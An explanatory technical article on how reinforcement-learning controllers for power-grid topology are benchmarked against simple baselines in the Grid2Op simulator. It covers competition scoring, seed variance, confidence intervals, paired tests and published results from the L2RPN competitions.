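# Evaluating reinforcement-learning controllers for critical infrastructure against simple baseline strategies

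## How learned controllers run a grid, and the simple strategies they are compared with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Engineers have used it to train programs, called learned controllers, that run power grids, cooling plants and similar infrastructure. Researchers usually judge a learned controller by comparing its results with those of a simpler strategy, called a baseline, on the same task. Some baselines are very weak. A controller that does better than leaving the system alone may still do worse than a program that tries every available action in a simulator and takes the best one. Beating a baseline therefore means little unless we know which baseline the researchers used and how carefully they built it.

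Most of the work on power grids uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in 2019 and has run them on Grid2Op since 2020. The motive is that wind and solar output varies with the weather, which makes flows harder to predict, and that operators have fewer power stations they can turn up or down on request. For the Netherlands, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, cite projections that consumption will grow 30% between 2024 and 2033, and they expect the share of controllable sources to fall by about 40%.

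### What an operator does about an overloaded line

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from generators to the substations that feed local networks. Its operators keep every line within its thermal limit, hold the voltage in a safe range and match generation to demand. Research on learned controllers mostly concerns the thermal limit. Too much current heats a line, making it sag towards the ground, and can damage cables and transformers. Protection equipment or an operator disconnects the overloaded line before such damage occurs.

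Disconnecting a line protects it, but its flow moves onto the remaining lines and can push one of them over its own limit. Electricity divides among the available paths according to the physics of the network, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. If a second line trips, the rest carry still more, and the cascade may end in a blackout. The grid operator Elia Group models this process as a loop. Its software finds the elements that an overload or a protection relay would trip, removes them, recomputes the flows and checks again. The loop stops when no more elements would trip, when it reaches a set depth or when the flow calculation no longer converges.

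Operators therefore plan for a failure before it happens. A grid has N-1 security if it would stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* documentation distinguishes two versions. Under the strict version, the grid must stay within limits with no further action. The looser version requires only that, for every possible loss, some quick corrective action would bring the grid back within limits. A grid can pass this looser test at every step and still fail it over a whole afternoon, because a battery that can relieve a line at any given moment may run empty long before the lost component returns.

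The usual remedy for a line near its limit is redispatch, in which one generator produces less and another produces more. This costs money because producers have to stay flexible. A topology action instead changes the grid's connections, either by disconnecting or reconnecting a line or by rearranging the connections inside a substation. A substation has several busbars, the conductors to which its lines, generators and loads attach (Grid2Op assumes two by default). When everything is connected to one busbar, the substation acts as a single node of the network. Moving some of the connections to another busbar splits the substation into two nodes, which changes the routes power takes. Van der Sar and colleagues describe topology as an underused tool, even though the equipment already exists and switching costs almost nothing. Much of the interest in learned controllers comes from the hope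 of using topology more.

### Reinforcement learning, with the grid as the example

At each step the controller receives the grid's state: the loading of every line, the output of each generator, the demand at each load and the current topology. It picks an action, and the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward.

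Training maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below one. At the common value of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A learned controller may therefore outperform a search that looks only one step ahead, because an action with a mediocre immediate result can still earn a high total if it makes the grid easier to manage later.

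Researchers design the reward used to train a controller, and it is seldom the quantity they report at the end. A common choice adds up a score for spare capacity across all lines. Each line contributes 1 − (1 − m)², where m is the unused share of its capacity. A line at half its limit contributes 0.75, a line at 90% contributes 0.19, and a line at or over its limit contributes nothing, however large the overload. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a scaled version of this reward for training, then compares controllers by how long they keep the grid running. Other designers have added large penalties for a blackout or given one point for every step survived.

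The policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. The most popular training algorithm in this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs the network through many simulated days, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much any one update can change the policy. Training happens in a simulator because a controller that learns by trial and error will black out the grid many times.

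Training also depends on chance. A number called the seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training, so the same code with a different seed produces a different controller, sometimes a very different one. De Mol and colleagues trained each design with ten seeds. For one design in their hardest setting, the seeds fell into two groups, one of which stayed at a clearly lower level of performance, so a result from a single seed could have come from either group.

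### One five-minute step in Grid2Op

The simulator runs on scenarios. A scenario is a fixed time series of demand, generation and events, and the developers liken it to a level of a video game in Grid2Op's *Environment* documentation. On the standard 14-bus test grid one scenario covers 28 days, or 8,064 steps of five minutes. Researchers train on some scenarios and hold others back for testing. Grid2Op's developers give the order of events within a step, and the default limits appear in Grid2Op's *Parameters* documentation:

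1. The controller submits an action. By default it may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step.
2. The simulator loads the next values of demand and planned generation from the scenario.
3. It sets the output of each generator and storage unit, including any change the controller ordered. If no feasible setting exists, the scenario ends.
4. It applies the switching, along with any line outage from maintenance or an attack, and solves the power-flow equations. If the solver finds no solution, the scenario ends.
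5. It imitates the protection equipment. A line trips after two steps above its limit, or at once if its flow passes a much higher threshold, such as twice the limit. Every trip changes the flows, so the simulator returns to the solver and checks again until no more lines trip.
6. It updates its counters, calculates the reward and hands the controller a new observation.

Any cascade finishes within item 5, before the controller can act again. The tripped lines then stay out for ten steps by default, or 50 minutes of simulated time. If a load or generator is disconnected from the grid, the simulator records a blackout and ends the scenario. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) names line overload as the main cause of such blackouts and, like many other papers, measures a controller by the number of steps it survives.

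The controller receives only present values, not the rest of the scenario, but the observation includes a forecast model on which it can test an action before taking it. Several of the baselines depend on these tests. Grid2Op also handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so the controller has a narrower task than a human operator.

For most of those steps, a typical learned controller is switched off. Designers set an activation threshold for line loading, and a fixed rule takes no action while every line is below it. In the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues review, the threshold ranges from 60% to 100% of capacity, with a median of 95%. One of the two winning teams of 2019 introduced this method, and the later competition entries kept it. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses the term "hazard-gated" control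 for it. The method speeds up training because the network no longer has to learn to do nothing when every line is below the threshold. The training algorithm adds up the rewards that accrue while the controller is off and credits them to its last decision.

*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* limits both learning and planning to risky moments. Most designs also leave other jobs to fixed rules, such as reconnecting a lost line or restoring the original layout once the danger has passed. An evaluation then tests a neural network combined with a set of rules, so a fair baseline needs the same rules. Van der Sar and colleagues give their search baseline the same threshold, list of actions and reconnection rule as the learned controllers.

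Many scenarios add an opponent, the part of the simulation that disconnects lines to imitate faults or attacks. In the 14-bus experiments of de Mol and colleagues, it picks at random from four lines and disconnects its target for four hours, with a twelve-hour cooldown between attacks. A budget limits the opponent's attacks, because if it could cut every line around a town, it could black the town out whatever the controller did. According to the Grid2Op documentation, surviving an opponent that always found the worst line to cut would show that a controller can keep the grid N-1 secure with corrective actions. Such an opponent is very hard to build, so the simulator relies on random choice and rules of thumb. Surviving a random opponent with four targets is much weaker evidence of N-1 security.

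### The baselines, from weak to strong

The do-nothing baseline never acts, so it needs no information or computing. It shows how hard a scenario is when nobody intervenes. According to Grid2Op's *Agent* documentation, doing nothing is "often the best solution", unlike in most reinforcement-learning problems. A random controller picks from the list of available actions and needs no other information. It probably does worse than inaction on most grids, because an arbitrary switch is more likely to disturb a sound layout than to improve it.

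A reconnection baseline restores power lines that have been disconnected. The simplest form uses only a list of which lines are out and whether their waiting time has passed. Grid2Op's version also simulates each possible reconnection and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, which takes at most a handful of simulations. Reconnection is a sensible minimum strategy against an opponent that keeps cutting lines, because a grid with more lines in service is usually more robust.

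A threshold rule takes an action when a measurement crosses a set value. One rule in use disconnects a line after a sustained overload, before the protection equipment disconnects it and imposes a long lockout. Another restores the grid's original layout when the highest loading falls below a set value, which is between 80% and 95% in the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues list. These rules need live measurements and almost no computing, but how well they work depends on their settings. A calibrated rule has settings that match good practice or were tuned for the task, and it can be much harder to beat than the same rule with careless settings. At a real site, the natural baseline is the incumbent controller, the system that already runs the plant, which may be a set of calibrated rules.

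An expert system encodes what engineers know about relieving an overload. The one in L2RPN Baselines' *ExpertAgent* needs a network model and a simulator but no training. It estimates how the flow on an overloaded line would spread through the grid if that line went out of service, and uses this estimate to rank the topology actions. It then simulates only the few highest-ranked actions and carries out the one that performs best.

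The greedy baseline skips the ranking and simulates every available action one step ahead. It then takes the action that gives the lowest maximum line loading or the highest reward. On the 14-bus grid, one decision can take 178 simulations. A more cautious variant also checks each action against the loss of each line on a list, so a list of ten lines would raise the count to 1,780. Greedy search needs no training, but it needs a good simulator at the moment of decision and ignores everything beyond the next step. Van der Sar and colleagues consider a learned controller that comes close to greedy search "usually quite good", which suggests that the baseline is strong.

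Optimisation-based controllers calculate an action from equations instead of trying a list of candidates. Grid2Op's *Using “optimization” technique* documentation outlines the method: write a simplified model of the grid as an optimisation problem, update it with the latest observation, run a solver and convert the answer into an action. The agent in L2RPN Baselines' *OptimCVXPY* does this at every step, but only for continuous quantities such as generator output, so it cannot switch topology. Model predictive control optimises a plan over a short horizon, carries out the first step, then observes the system and plans again. It needs a model of how the system evolves, forecasts of demand and generation, and a solver fast enough to finish before the next decision. When these are available, it is a demanding baseline because it plans ahead, as a learned controller is supposed to. It may perform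 worse than greedy search if its model is poor, and the two are hard to rank in general because they often control different things.

### Why switching choices multiply, and what that says for learning

The main argument for learning is that a grid's topology has too many possible configurations to search. One substation with two busbars and n connected elements has 2ⁿ ways to assign the elements to the busbars, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ if mirror images are counted once. If k of the elements are generators or loads, 2ᵏ − 1 of these layouts are unusable because they leave a generator or load on a busbar with no line. A substation with four lines, one generator and one load has n = 6 and k = 2, so it has 32 − 3 = 29 usable layouts.

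If a controller may change one substation per step, the number of actions it can choose from is the sum of these numbers, while the number of possible topologies for the whole grid is their product. Ten substations of this kind would give 290 single actions but about 4 × 10¹⁴ topologies. De Mol and colleagues count 178 single actions and about 390 billion topologies for the 14-bus grid. Even the five-bus toy grid has 58 actions and 31,320 topologies.

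Even the one-step search becomes difficult on larger grids. The 36-substation competition grid has 66,810 substation actions, and the 118-substation grid of 2022 has 72,957. These totals are close despite the difference in grid size because each element added to a substation doubles its number of layouts. A single substation with 17 elements has 65,536 layouts before the stranded cases are excluded, so one large substation can account for nearly all of a grid's substation actions.

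Looking further ahead makes the search much larger. A useful topology may take several switches to reach, one per step, and the 14-bus grid already has 5.6 million sequences of three actions. Exact optimisation is also difficult. With all topology actions included, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Existing methods simplify it by treating only a few substations, using linear approximations that ignore voltage, or solving for a single moment. A learned controller does its heavy computation in advance, during training. It then needs only one pass through a neural network to choose an action, and its training objective already includes the later consequences.

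This argument is reasonable, but the figure of 390 billion topologies overstates it. On the larger grids, most designers first cut the action list to between 0.3% and 2.8% of its full size, usually by running a greedy search in advance and keeping the actions it picks most often. The learned controller then chooses among a few hundred or a few thousand actions, and greedy search can use the same short list. Safety requirements also shrink the problem. When de Mol and colleagues excluded layouts in which a busbar depends on a single line, the 14-bus grid went from 178 actions to 73, and from 390 billion topologies to about 330,000. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 controller that managed nearly all of its week-long 14-bus scenarios with very few topologies, switching at only three substations.

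Many real designs also save less computing time than a pure neural network would. Several competition entries have the network propose candidate actions and then simulate them before acting, and others start training by imitating a greedy search. Learned controllers are harder to audit, which simulation counts don't measure. An engineer can read a threshold rule, and can see which predicted loading determined a greedy search's choice. A neural network does not by itself show why it chose an action, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats human operators' ability to audit a network's recommendations as a separate hurdle for high-stakes use. The remaining arguments for learning are that it can plan several steps ahead and decide quickly, and a comparison with the do-nothing baseline tests neither.

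## What a comparison with a baseline measures

Greedy search looks only one step ahead, so comparing it with a learned controller can test whether learning helps with planning. If both have the same actions and forecasts, and the learned controller keeps the grid running longer, it has probably learned something that one-step simulation misses. A comparison with the do-nothing baseline shows only whether acting helps. This is useful because a badly trained controller can do worse than inaction, but a few sensible rules might also beat doing nothing.

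Engineers at a real site have to decide whether to replace the incumbent controller. If the new controller only matches it, they have reason to keep the incumbent, because a replacement costs money and may fail in ways nobody has seen yet. If the new controller performs better, the incumbent may have been poorly tuned, and retuning it might have brought the same gain for much less money. Researchers should therefore also test a calibrated rule before they credit the gain to learning.

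Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish demonstrations, which show what an engineered system can do, from scientific studies, which test a falsifiable hypothesis. They value both but warn against conflating them. A controller that keeps a test grid running for a month when the do-nothing baseline fails within days is a good demonstration, but the result doesn't show whether the success came mainly from the neural network, the hand-written rules around it or the simulator.

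### Normalised scores

Raw survival rates from an easy grid and a hard one are not comparable, so researchers often rescale results between two fixed points:

normalised score = (controller − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline)

A controller that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. In research on Atari video games, the baseline is typically random play and the reference is an average human (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). On a power grid, the baseline might be a controller that does nothing and the reference might be a greedy search.

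Take an invented example in which do-nothing survives 20% of the time steps, greedy search 95% and a learned controller 90%. The same three numbers give very different impressions depending on the calculation:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival as a multiple of do-nothing | 90 ÷ 20 | 4.5 times |
| Share of the gap between do-nothing and greedy | (90 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) | 93% |
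| Share of the gap between do-nothing and full survival | (90 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) | 87.5% |
| Lost time as a multiple of greedy's | (100 − 90) ÷ (100 − 95) | 2 times |

All four are correct. The first depends heavily on how hard the scenarios are: if do-nothing had survived 60%, the multiple would fall from 4.5 to 1.5 with no change in the learned controller. For reliability, the last row is the most informative. Over a 28-day scenario the learned controller loses 2.8 days and greedy search 1.4. (These aren't forecasts of how long an outage would last, because the simulator stops at the blackout and counts everything after it as lost.)

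Normalised scores also become unstable when the baseline and the reference are close together. If do-nothing survives 93% of a mild scenario and greedy survives 95%, a controller that survives 91% scores −1. When researchers average the scores, this two-point shortfall can cancel a large gain on a hard scenario. Readers can't see this from normalised scores alone, so a report needs to include the raw figures too.

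### The L2RPN scale

The L2RPN competitions use a scale with more fixed points. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 version, which gave −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching the do-nothing result, 80 for completing the scenario, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs. The leaderboard showed the average over 24 week-long scenarios, two for each month.

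The scale measures cost, which is related to survival but not the same. Grid2Op's scoring code adds up the cost of running the grid until the scenario ends. After a blackout, it charges all remaining demand at the price of the most expensive generator. To find the cost that earns 80 points, the code runs a simple line-reconnecting agent with automatic disconnection of overloaded lines switched off, so overloads cannot start a cascade. A score of 100 corresponds to 80% of the energy losses in that run. The code interpolates linearly between these points. If the invented example were a single scenario with constant demand and negligible running costs, the learned controller would score about 70 and greedy search about 75.

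When do-nothing completes a scenario, the 80-point mark no longer applies, and a controller that only matches do-nothing scores 0. In *0 Score Issue*, a competitor posting as djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent had scored zero after finishing a whole scenario without a blackout. The organisers replied that do-nothing had finished it too and that the agent had not reduced the losses. If do-nothing completes five of ten scenarios, a controller that completes all ten without saving any energy would average about 40, which looks like failure to anyone who reads the scale as a percentage.

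Scores just below zero have the opposite problem. Marot and colleagues found that agents could lose up to 20 points for falling only a few steps short of do-nothing. This can happen when do-nothing fails early. If it lasts 15 steps, the range from −100 to 0 covers only those 15 steps, so a controller that lasts 12 scores about −20. No competitor in 2020 earned any of the 20 points for reducing losses, so the top of the scale went unused.

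Some papers report the average reward instead of the scale, which is harder to interpret because nearly every design has its own reward function. Van der Sar and colleagues recommend rerunning other people's controllers for a fair comparison, but warn that changes to Grid2Op can make old code difficult to run.

### How seeds change the verdict

Patterson and colleagues liken a training algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each trained controller to one animal. One controller's performance is weak evidence about the algorithm, just as one rat's time through a maze is weak evidence about the subspecies.

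Suppose the learned controller's 90% in the earlier example is the mean of five seeds, which survived 84%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 96% of the time steps. The standard deviation s is about 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s ÷ √n

where n is the number of seeds and t, which allows for having estimated the spread from so few runs, is 2.776 for five. The interval runs from about 84.4 to 95.6. Greedy search has no training seed, so its score on fixed scenarios stays at 95, inside the interval. Five seeds therefore leave open whether the training method is worse than greedy search on average. They don't show that the two are equal either, since the interval also contains 85.

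The choice of formula can reverse this conclusion. Many papers, including *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, use a shortcut that replaces t with 1.96, whatever the number of runs.

On these five scores, the formula in that 2026 paper gives an interval of 86.1 to 93.9, which excludes greedy search's score of 95. A reader would conclude that greedy search is better. The formula is a shortcut that works well with dozens of runs but gives intervals that are too narrow with five.

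Researchers who published only their best seed could report that the controller beat greedy search, 96% to 95%. With the worst seed, the controller would lose 16% of the time, more than three times as often as greedy search. Picking a good seed is reasonable, because an operator would install only one of the five trained controllers. The honest way to do this is to choose the controller on one set of scenarios and report its result on another.

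Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally pass as strong evidence that the two groups came from different algorithms. This was only one of 126 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, so it cannot show how often such a difference appears. The result was still troubling because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes, every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

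Agarwal and colleagues then measured the effect on a whole benchmark. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and drew small samples from the results to imitate published studies, most of which had used three or five runs. The median scores varied so much between samples that the published ranking of two algorithms may be wrong. They estimated that dependable medians require 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research projects, and recommended that researchers report an interval with every score.

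A standard formula gives the number of seeds each method needs before a comparison can reliably detect a difference Δ:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, with σ at 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. That value of σ comes from training language models, and grid researchers would have to measure their own. If theirs were similar, a comparison with five seeds per method could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. When the baseline is greedy search, which needs no seeds, the learned controller needs roughly half as many.

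Recent studies vary widely in how many seeds they use. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and settled on ten. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50. Van der Sar and colleagues used five in their work on grids. But more seeds do not help if a report gives only the mean. When results split into a good group and a bad group, as they did for one of de Mol and colleagues' designs, the mean may not match the performance of any trained controller.

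### Paired runs and rare failures

Scenarios differ in difficulty. A winter week with high demand is harder for every strategy, so a controller tested on more of these weeks than the baseline will look worse. Researchers can remove this source of noise by running the controller and the baseline on the same scenarios and analysing the difference on each one.

In another invented case, greedy search has survival rates of 98%, 60%, 95% and 75% in four scenarios, and the learned controller has 95%, 56%, 93% and 71%. Each strategy's rate varies by almost 40 points across the scenarios, but the learned controller is behind in all four, by 2 to 4 points. The 95% interval for the average difference is −4.8 to −1.7 points, a clear loss for the learned controller. An analysis that treated the eight results as unrelated would give an interval extending more than 30 points on either side of the average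 difference, too wide to show the loss.

Pairing narrows the interval only when both strategies score poorly on the same scenarios. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) lists the scores of two agents from the first competition, SD and LB, on ten scenarios, on a scale where an oracle scores 100. LB averages about 72 and SD about 43. SD leads by 11 points on the first scenario, but on the second LB scores 90.2 and SD −10.5. The agents do well on such different scenarios that the paired interval for the average difference, roughly 7 to 52 points, is slightly wider than an unpaired one. The table is still useful because it shows that the second scenario alone accounts for about a third of LB's total lead.

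For a paired test in simulation, researchers fix both the scenario and the environment's random seed, following the advice in Grid2Op's scoring code. The two controllers may still face different attacks. In one 2020 track, the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines, and a controller's own actions affect which lines those are. At a live site, nobody can rerun a day with a different controller, so some trials alternate the two controllers from day to day.

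Training seeds and test scenarios are separate sources of variation. Five controllers tested on 100 scenarios each are not 500 independent tests of the training method, because all 100 runs of a controller share the same training. Running one controller on many scenarios shows how it copes with different conditions, but estimating how much another training run might differ requires training controllers with several seeds.

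Averages can also hide failures that matter to an operator. Suppose one controller survives 95% of the steps in each of 20 scenarios before a blackout, while a second completes 19 scenarios and fails at the first step of the 20th. Both have an average survival rate of 95%, but the first had 20 blackouts and the second had only one, though that one was by far the worst single result. Which controller is safer depends on what caused the failures and how often those conditions occur, and the average doesn't show either.

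A standard remedy from general reinforcement-learning research, the interquartile mean, can make this worse. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because it averages only the middle half of the runs, so a few extreme results don't distort a comparison. That is sensible for video games, but on a grid the discarded bottom quarter may contain all the blackouts, and in the example above the second controller would get a perfect 100. They also propose the performance profile, which suits infrastructure better because it plots the share of runs above each score and so keeps the bad runs visible. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reporting the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes when a system's main danger lies in rare events. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues more broadly against relying on average returns and simple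 rankings.

 

That 2025 paper calls for detailed analysis of how methods behave and where they fail. For a grid, this means examining each blackout. Even if a short test produces no blackouts, the controller's failure rate could still be higher than any operator would accept.

### How a comparison becomes unfair

The easiest way to show a gain is to compare against a weak baseline. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, attribute conflicting claims about learned controllers to untuned baselines, single seeds and a narrow range of test conditions. In their tests, a calibrated rule for scaling cloud servers cost less to run than any usable learned controller. They want researchers to document baseline tuning as carefully as the learning algorithm's settings.

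Learning algorithms are equally unreliable as baselines. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one algorithm on the same simulated robot, with the same network design, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With another algorithm, PPO, switching to a larger network lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180. A researcher could therefore get a weak baseline by choosing a poor implementation. The same sensitivity can also make learning look worse than it is. Van der Sar and colleagues kept PPO's training settings fixed across most of their experiments to limit computing costs, and acknowledge that the best settings may differ between designs, so a poor result for one design may reflect settings that suited another.

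Unequal information can favour either the baseline or the learned controller. Greedy search tests its actions on a model of the grid, and in a benchmark that model may be much more accurate than the one in a real control room. Its lead over a learned controller that acts without simulation could therefore shrink in practice. Learned controllers benefit from training on scenarios that resemble the test. Competitors in 2020 received hundreds of years of simulated operation to train on, and in one of the two tracks the test scenarios came from the same distribution as the training data. Greedy search doesn't use such data, and few real grids could supply as much.

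Computing time matters for similar reasons. The 2020 competition gave each agent 30 minutes on the evaluation platform and a score of −100 if it took longer. Even if an agent could spend all 30 minutes on one week-long scenario, it would have less than a second per step, although each step represents five minutes of real time. Such a limit keeps a competition manageable, but it penalises search for failing to reach a speed that no operator would require. The opposite mistake is to give greedy search unlimited time and ignore the delay. Van der Sar and colleagues report the average time each controller takes per decision, which lets readers judge whether a method would be fast enough.

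It is harder to tell how much learning contributed to a score when a controller also uses rules and simulation. All the top ten teams in each 2020 track simulated actions before taking them, including those that used reinforcement learning. In the track on changing energy mixes, the runner-up used no learning. It tried 200 chosen actions in a fixed order and scored 49.32, against the winner's 51.06. The small gap is good evidence that rules and simulation can account for most of a high score.

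The Huawei team, which came second in the other track, built an expert agent by hand that scored 40 to 45, according to Marot and colleagues. A network trained to imitate the expert scored about 40, and further training by reinforcement learning brought it close to 50. The whole controller beat the do-nothing baseline by almost 50 points, but reinforcement learning added only about 10 points compared with the imitating network and 5 to 10 compared with the expert. Researchers can measure such contributions with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component. For a grid controller, the most useful ablation keeps the rules and replaces the network with greedy search or no action.

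Choosing or tuning a controller by its scores on the test scenarios inflates its results, even when nobody intends it. Each time a team adjusts its controller after seeing a test score, the controller fits those scenarios a little better. To guard against this, the 2020 competition gave teams feedback on one hidden set of scenarios and computed the final ranking on another. Teams made more than 2,700 submissions during the feedback phase. The ranking of the best teams barely changed on the final set, but one team that had done well in the feedback phase lost 10 points that would have counted as skill if the competition had used only the first set.

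The choice of when to stop training can also inflate a controller's score. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the scores of some controllers still fluctuated late in training, with a typical standard deviation of 5 to 21 points between checkpoints (saved versions of one network). Reporting the best checkpoint would make those fluctuations look like an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had reported this kind of maximum while their rivals reported final scores. On the benchmark they examined, this difference in reporting affected scores more than the actual difference between the algorithms did. A baseline can benefit in the same way if researchers tune its threshold on the test scenarios, so they need a separate validation set for choosing both the checkpoint and the threshold.

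### What a fair report discloses

- The baselines, how the researchers tuned them, and how much tuning the learned controller received.
- The actions, forecasts, hand-written rules and computing time available to each strategy.
- The result of every training seed, and the rule for choosing a seed or checkpoint.
- The division of scenarios into training, validation and test sets, and any use of test results during development.
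- Raw survival rates and numbers of blackouts next to any normalised score, including those of do-nothing and the reference.
- Differences on each scenario, with a confidence interval and the worst cases.
- The result with the learned part removed and the rules left in place.
- The versions of the simulator, scenarios and code.

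## Results on simulated grids

Most of the best entries in the L2RPN competitions combined a neural network with hand-written rules and simulation. Of the two winners in 2019, one relied on its network alone to choose actions, while the other simulated its network's top suggestions and carried out the one that performed best. Most later winners kept some form of this simulation step. In the second competition of 2020, the entry that won both tracks used its network only to shortlist actions, then chose among them by simulation.

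Entries without reinforcement learning placed near the top in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 the runner-up waited until a line was in danger, simulated 208 actions and took the one with the lowest predicted loading. De Mol and colleagues call it an advanced expert system, but van der Sar and colleagues describe it as plain greedy search, with a neural network used only to decide when to alert a human. In 2022 the winner used a learned tree search, and the second- and third-place teams used no learning. The second-place team had tried reinforcement learning but got no better result with it. When the organisers repeated the competition in 2023, both top teams used networks trained first to imitate a greedy search and then improved through reinforcement learning. A separate optimiser adjusted the generators.

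These rankings compare whole systems, which teams built with different rules, action lists and amounts of effort. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a direct comparison. It studied advanced rule-based and learned controllers on the 36-substation grid with an opponent. Lehna and colleagues started from the Huawei team's 2020 design and added actions that would still work after the loss of a further line, which lengthened the list from 208 to 508. They also added a rule for restoring the original layout and improved the code. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the score rose from 46.89 to 49.12 on the L2RPN scale. Both scores are for learned controllers, and several parts changed at once, so the gain does not measure what reinforcement learning contributed. In 2024 the same group raised average survival on the 118-substation grid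 from 1,160 steps to 1,436. The new part was again a search, this time through complete topologies that had kept the grid safe in earlier simulations.

### A learned choice among greedy proposals

De Mol and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in four settings: a 5-bus grid and the 14-bus grid, each with and without a random opponent. The 14-bus grid had 1,004 scenarios. They used 70% of the scenarios for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. All controllers shared a 95% activation threshold and a rule that reconnected lost lines. Between 3 and 6 a.m., they also restored the original layout, but only if a simulation predicted that every line would stay below 90%. The team tuned the training settings of each learned design with the same two-stage search. The differences in the results therefore come mostly from how each controller picks an action once a line is in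 danger.

The 5-bus grid without an opponent was too easy, since every controller except do-nothing completed every test scenario. The 14-bus grid distinguished between the controllers much better.

Their new design splits each decision in two. For every substation, a separate program proposes one new layout, or no change. A coordinator then picks one of the proposals. Either part can be a fixed procedure or a trained network, which allowed de Mol and colleagues to test several combinations. Their test results on the 14-bus grid, converted here to shares of the 8,064 steps, were:

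| Controller | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| Single learned controller | 83.6% | 6.4% |
| Greedy search | 95.7% | 7.7% |
| Greedy proposals, rule-based coordinator | 84.8% | 7.4% |
| Greedy proposals, learned coordinator | 97.4% | 11.5% |
| Learned proposals, learned coordinator | 93.1% | 13.9% |

Without an opponent, the single learned controller survives more than four times as long as the do-nothing baseline, but it still loses 16% of the time, compared with 4% for greedy search. With an opponent, greedy search lasts 52 hours on average and the single learned controller lasts 43. Even the best controller in the table fails within four days of a 28-day scenario.

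The three rows with greedy choices are the most informative because they nearly isolate what learning adds. Ordinary greedy search is equivalent to a coordinator that always takes the proposal with the lowest predicted loading, because the best action on the whole grid is also the best action at its own substation. The rule-based coordinator instead prioritizes the substation most at risk of overload. The learned coordinator learns how to choose from the same kind of proposals. When an opponent is present, it survives 48% longer than greedy search (924 steps against 622), but without one it survives less than 2% longer.

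De Mol and colleagues attribute the gain to long-term reasoning, since the coordinator trained on later rewards as well as immediate ones. Long-term reasoning would matter more when an opponent keeps removing lines, which fits the results.

The design also learned fastest. Its proposals are good from the start and do not change during training, so the network has only one choice to learn. When both parts learn together, a substation may propose a good action and get no credit for it because the coordinator picked another substation. The two parts also have to adapt to each other as they change. The fully learned design therefore performed worse than the single learned controller at first and overtook it only after moderate training.

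Greedy proposals with a learned coordinator did best on the validation scenarios during training, but in the final test with an opponent the fully learned design lasted longer, 1,122 steps against 924. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 1,030 and 890 steps. If each controller ran once on each of the roughly 200 test scenarios, the gap between the two designs is about twice its standard error, which leaves some doubt about their order. On the same assumption, the greedy-proposal design's lead over plain greedy search is about four times its standard error and is much less likely to be due to chance in the scenarios.

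Variation between training seeds is a bigger worry. For each design, the test results use the seed that did best in validation. Only the design with greedy proposals had seeds that split into two groups in the hardest setting. The better group beat greedy search by a wide margin, while the weaker group beat only the single learned controller. De Mol and colleagues show only the better seeds in their main graph for this setting. They tentatively suggest that the controller learns to prefer safer actions from only some outages, and that this learning happened with only certain seeds.

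Simulating every action at every decision also made training so slow that only two of the ten seeds finished. An operator would need several of these long runs to be reasonably sure of getting a good controller.

### How much the activation threshold decides

Van der Sar and colleagues found the same ranking on the 14-bus grid with their own controllers. Without an opponent, greedy search completed every validation scenario, while a single network trained with PPO survived 87% of the steps on average. With an opponent, greedy search survived 9.0% of the steps, compared with 5.7% for PPO trained against the opponent and 4.7% for PPO trained without it.

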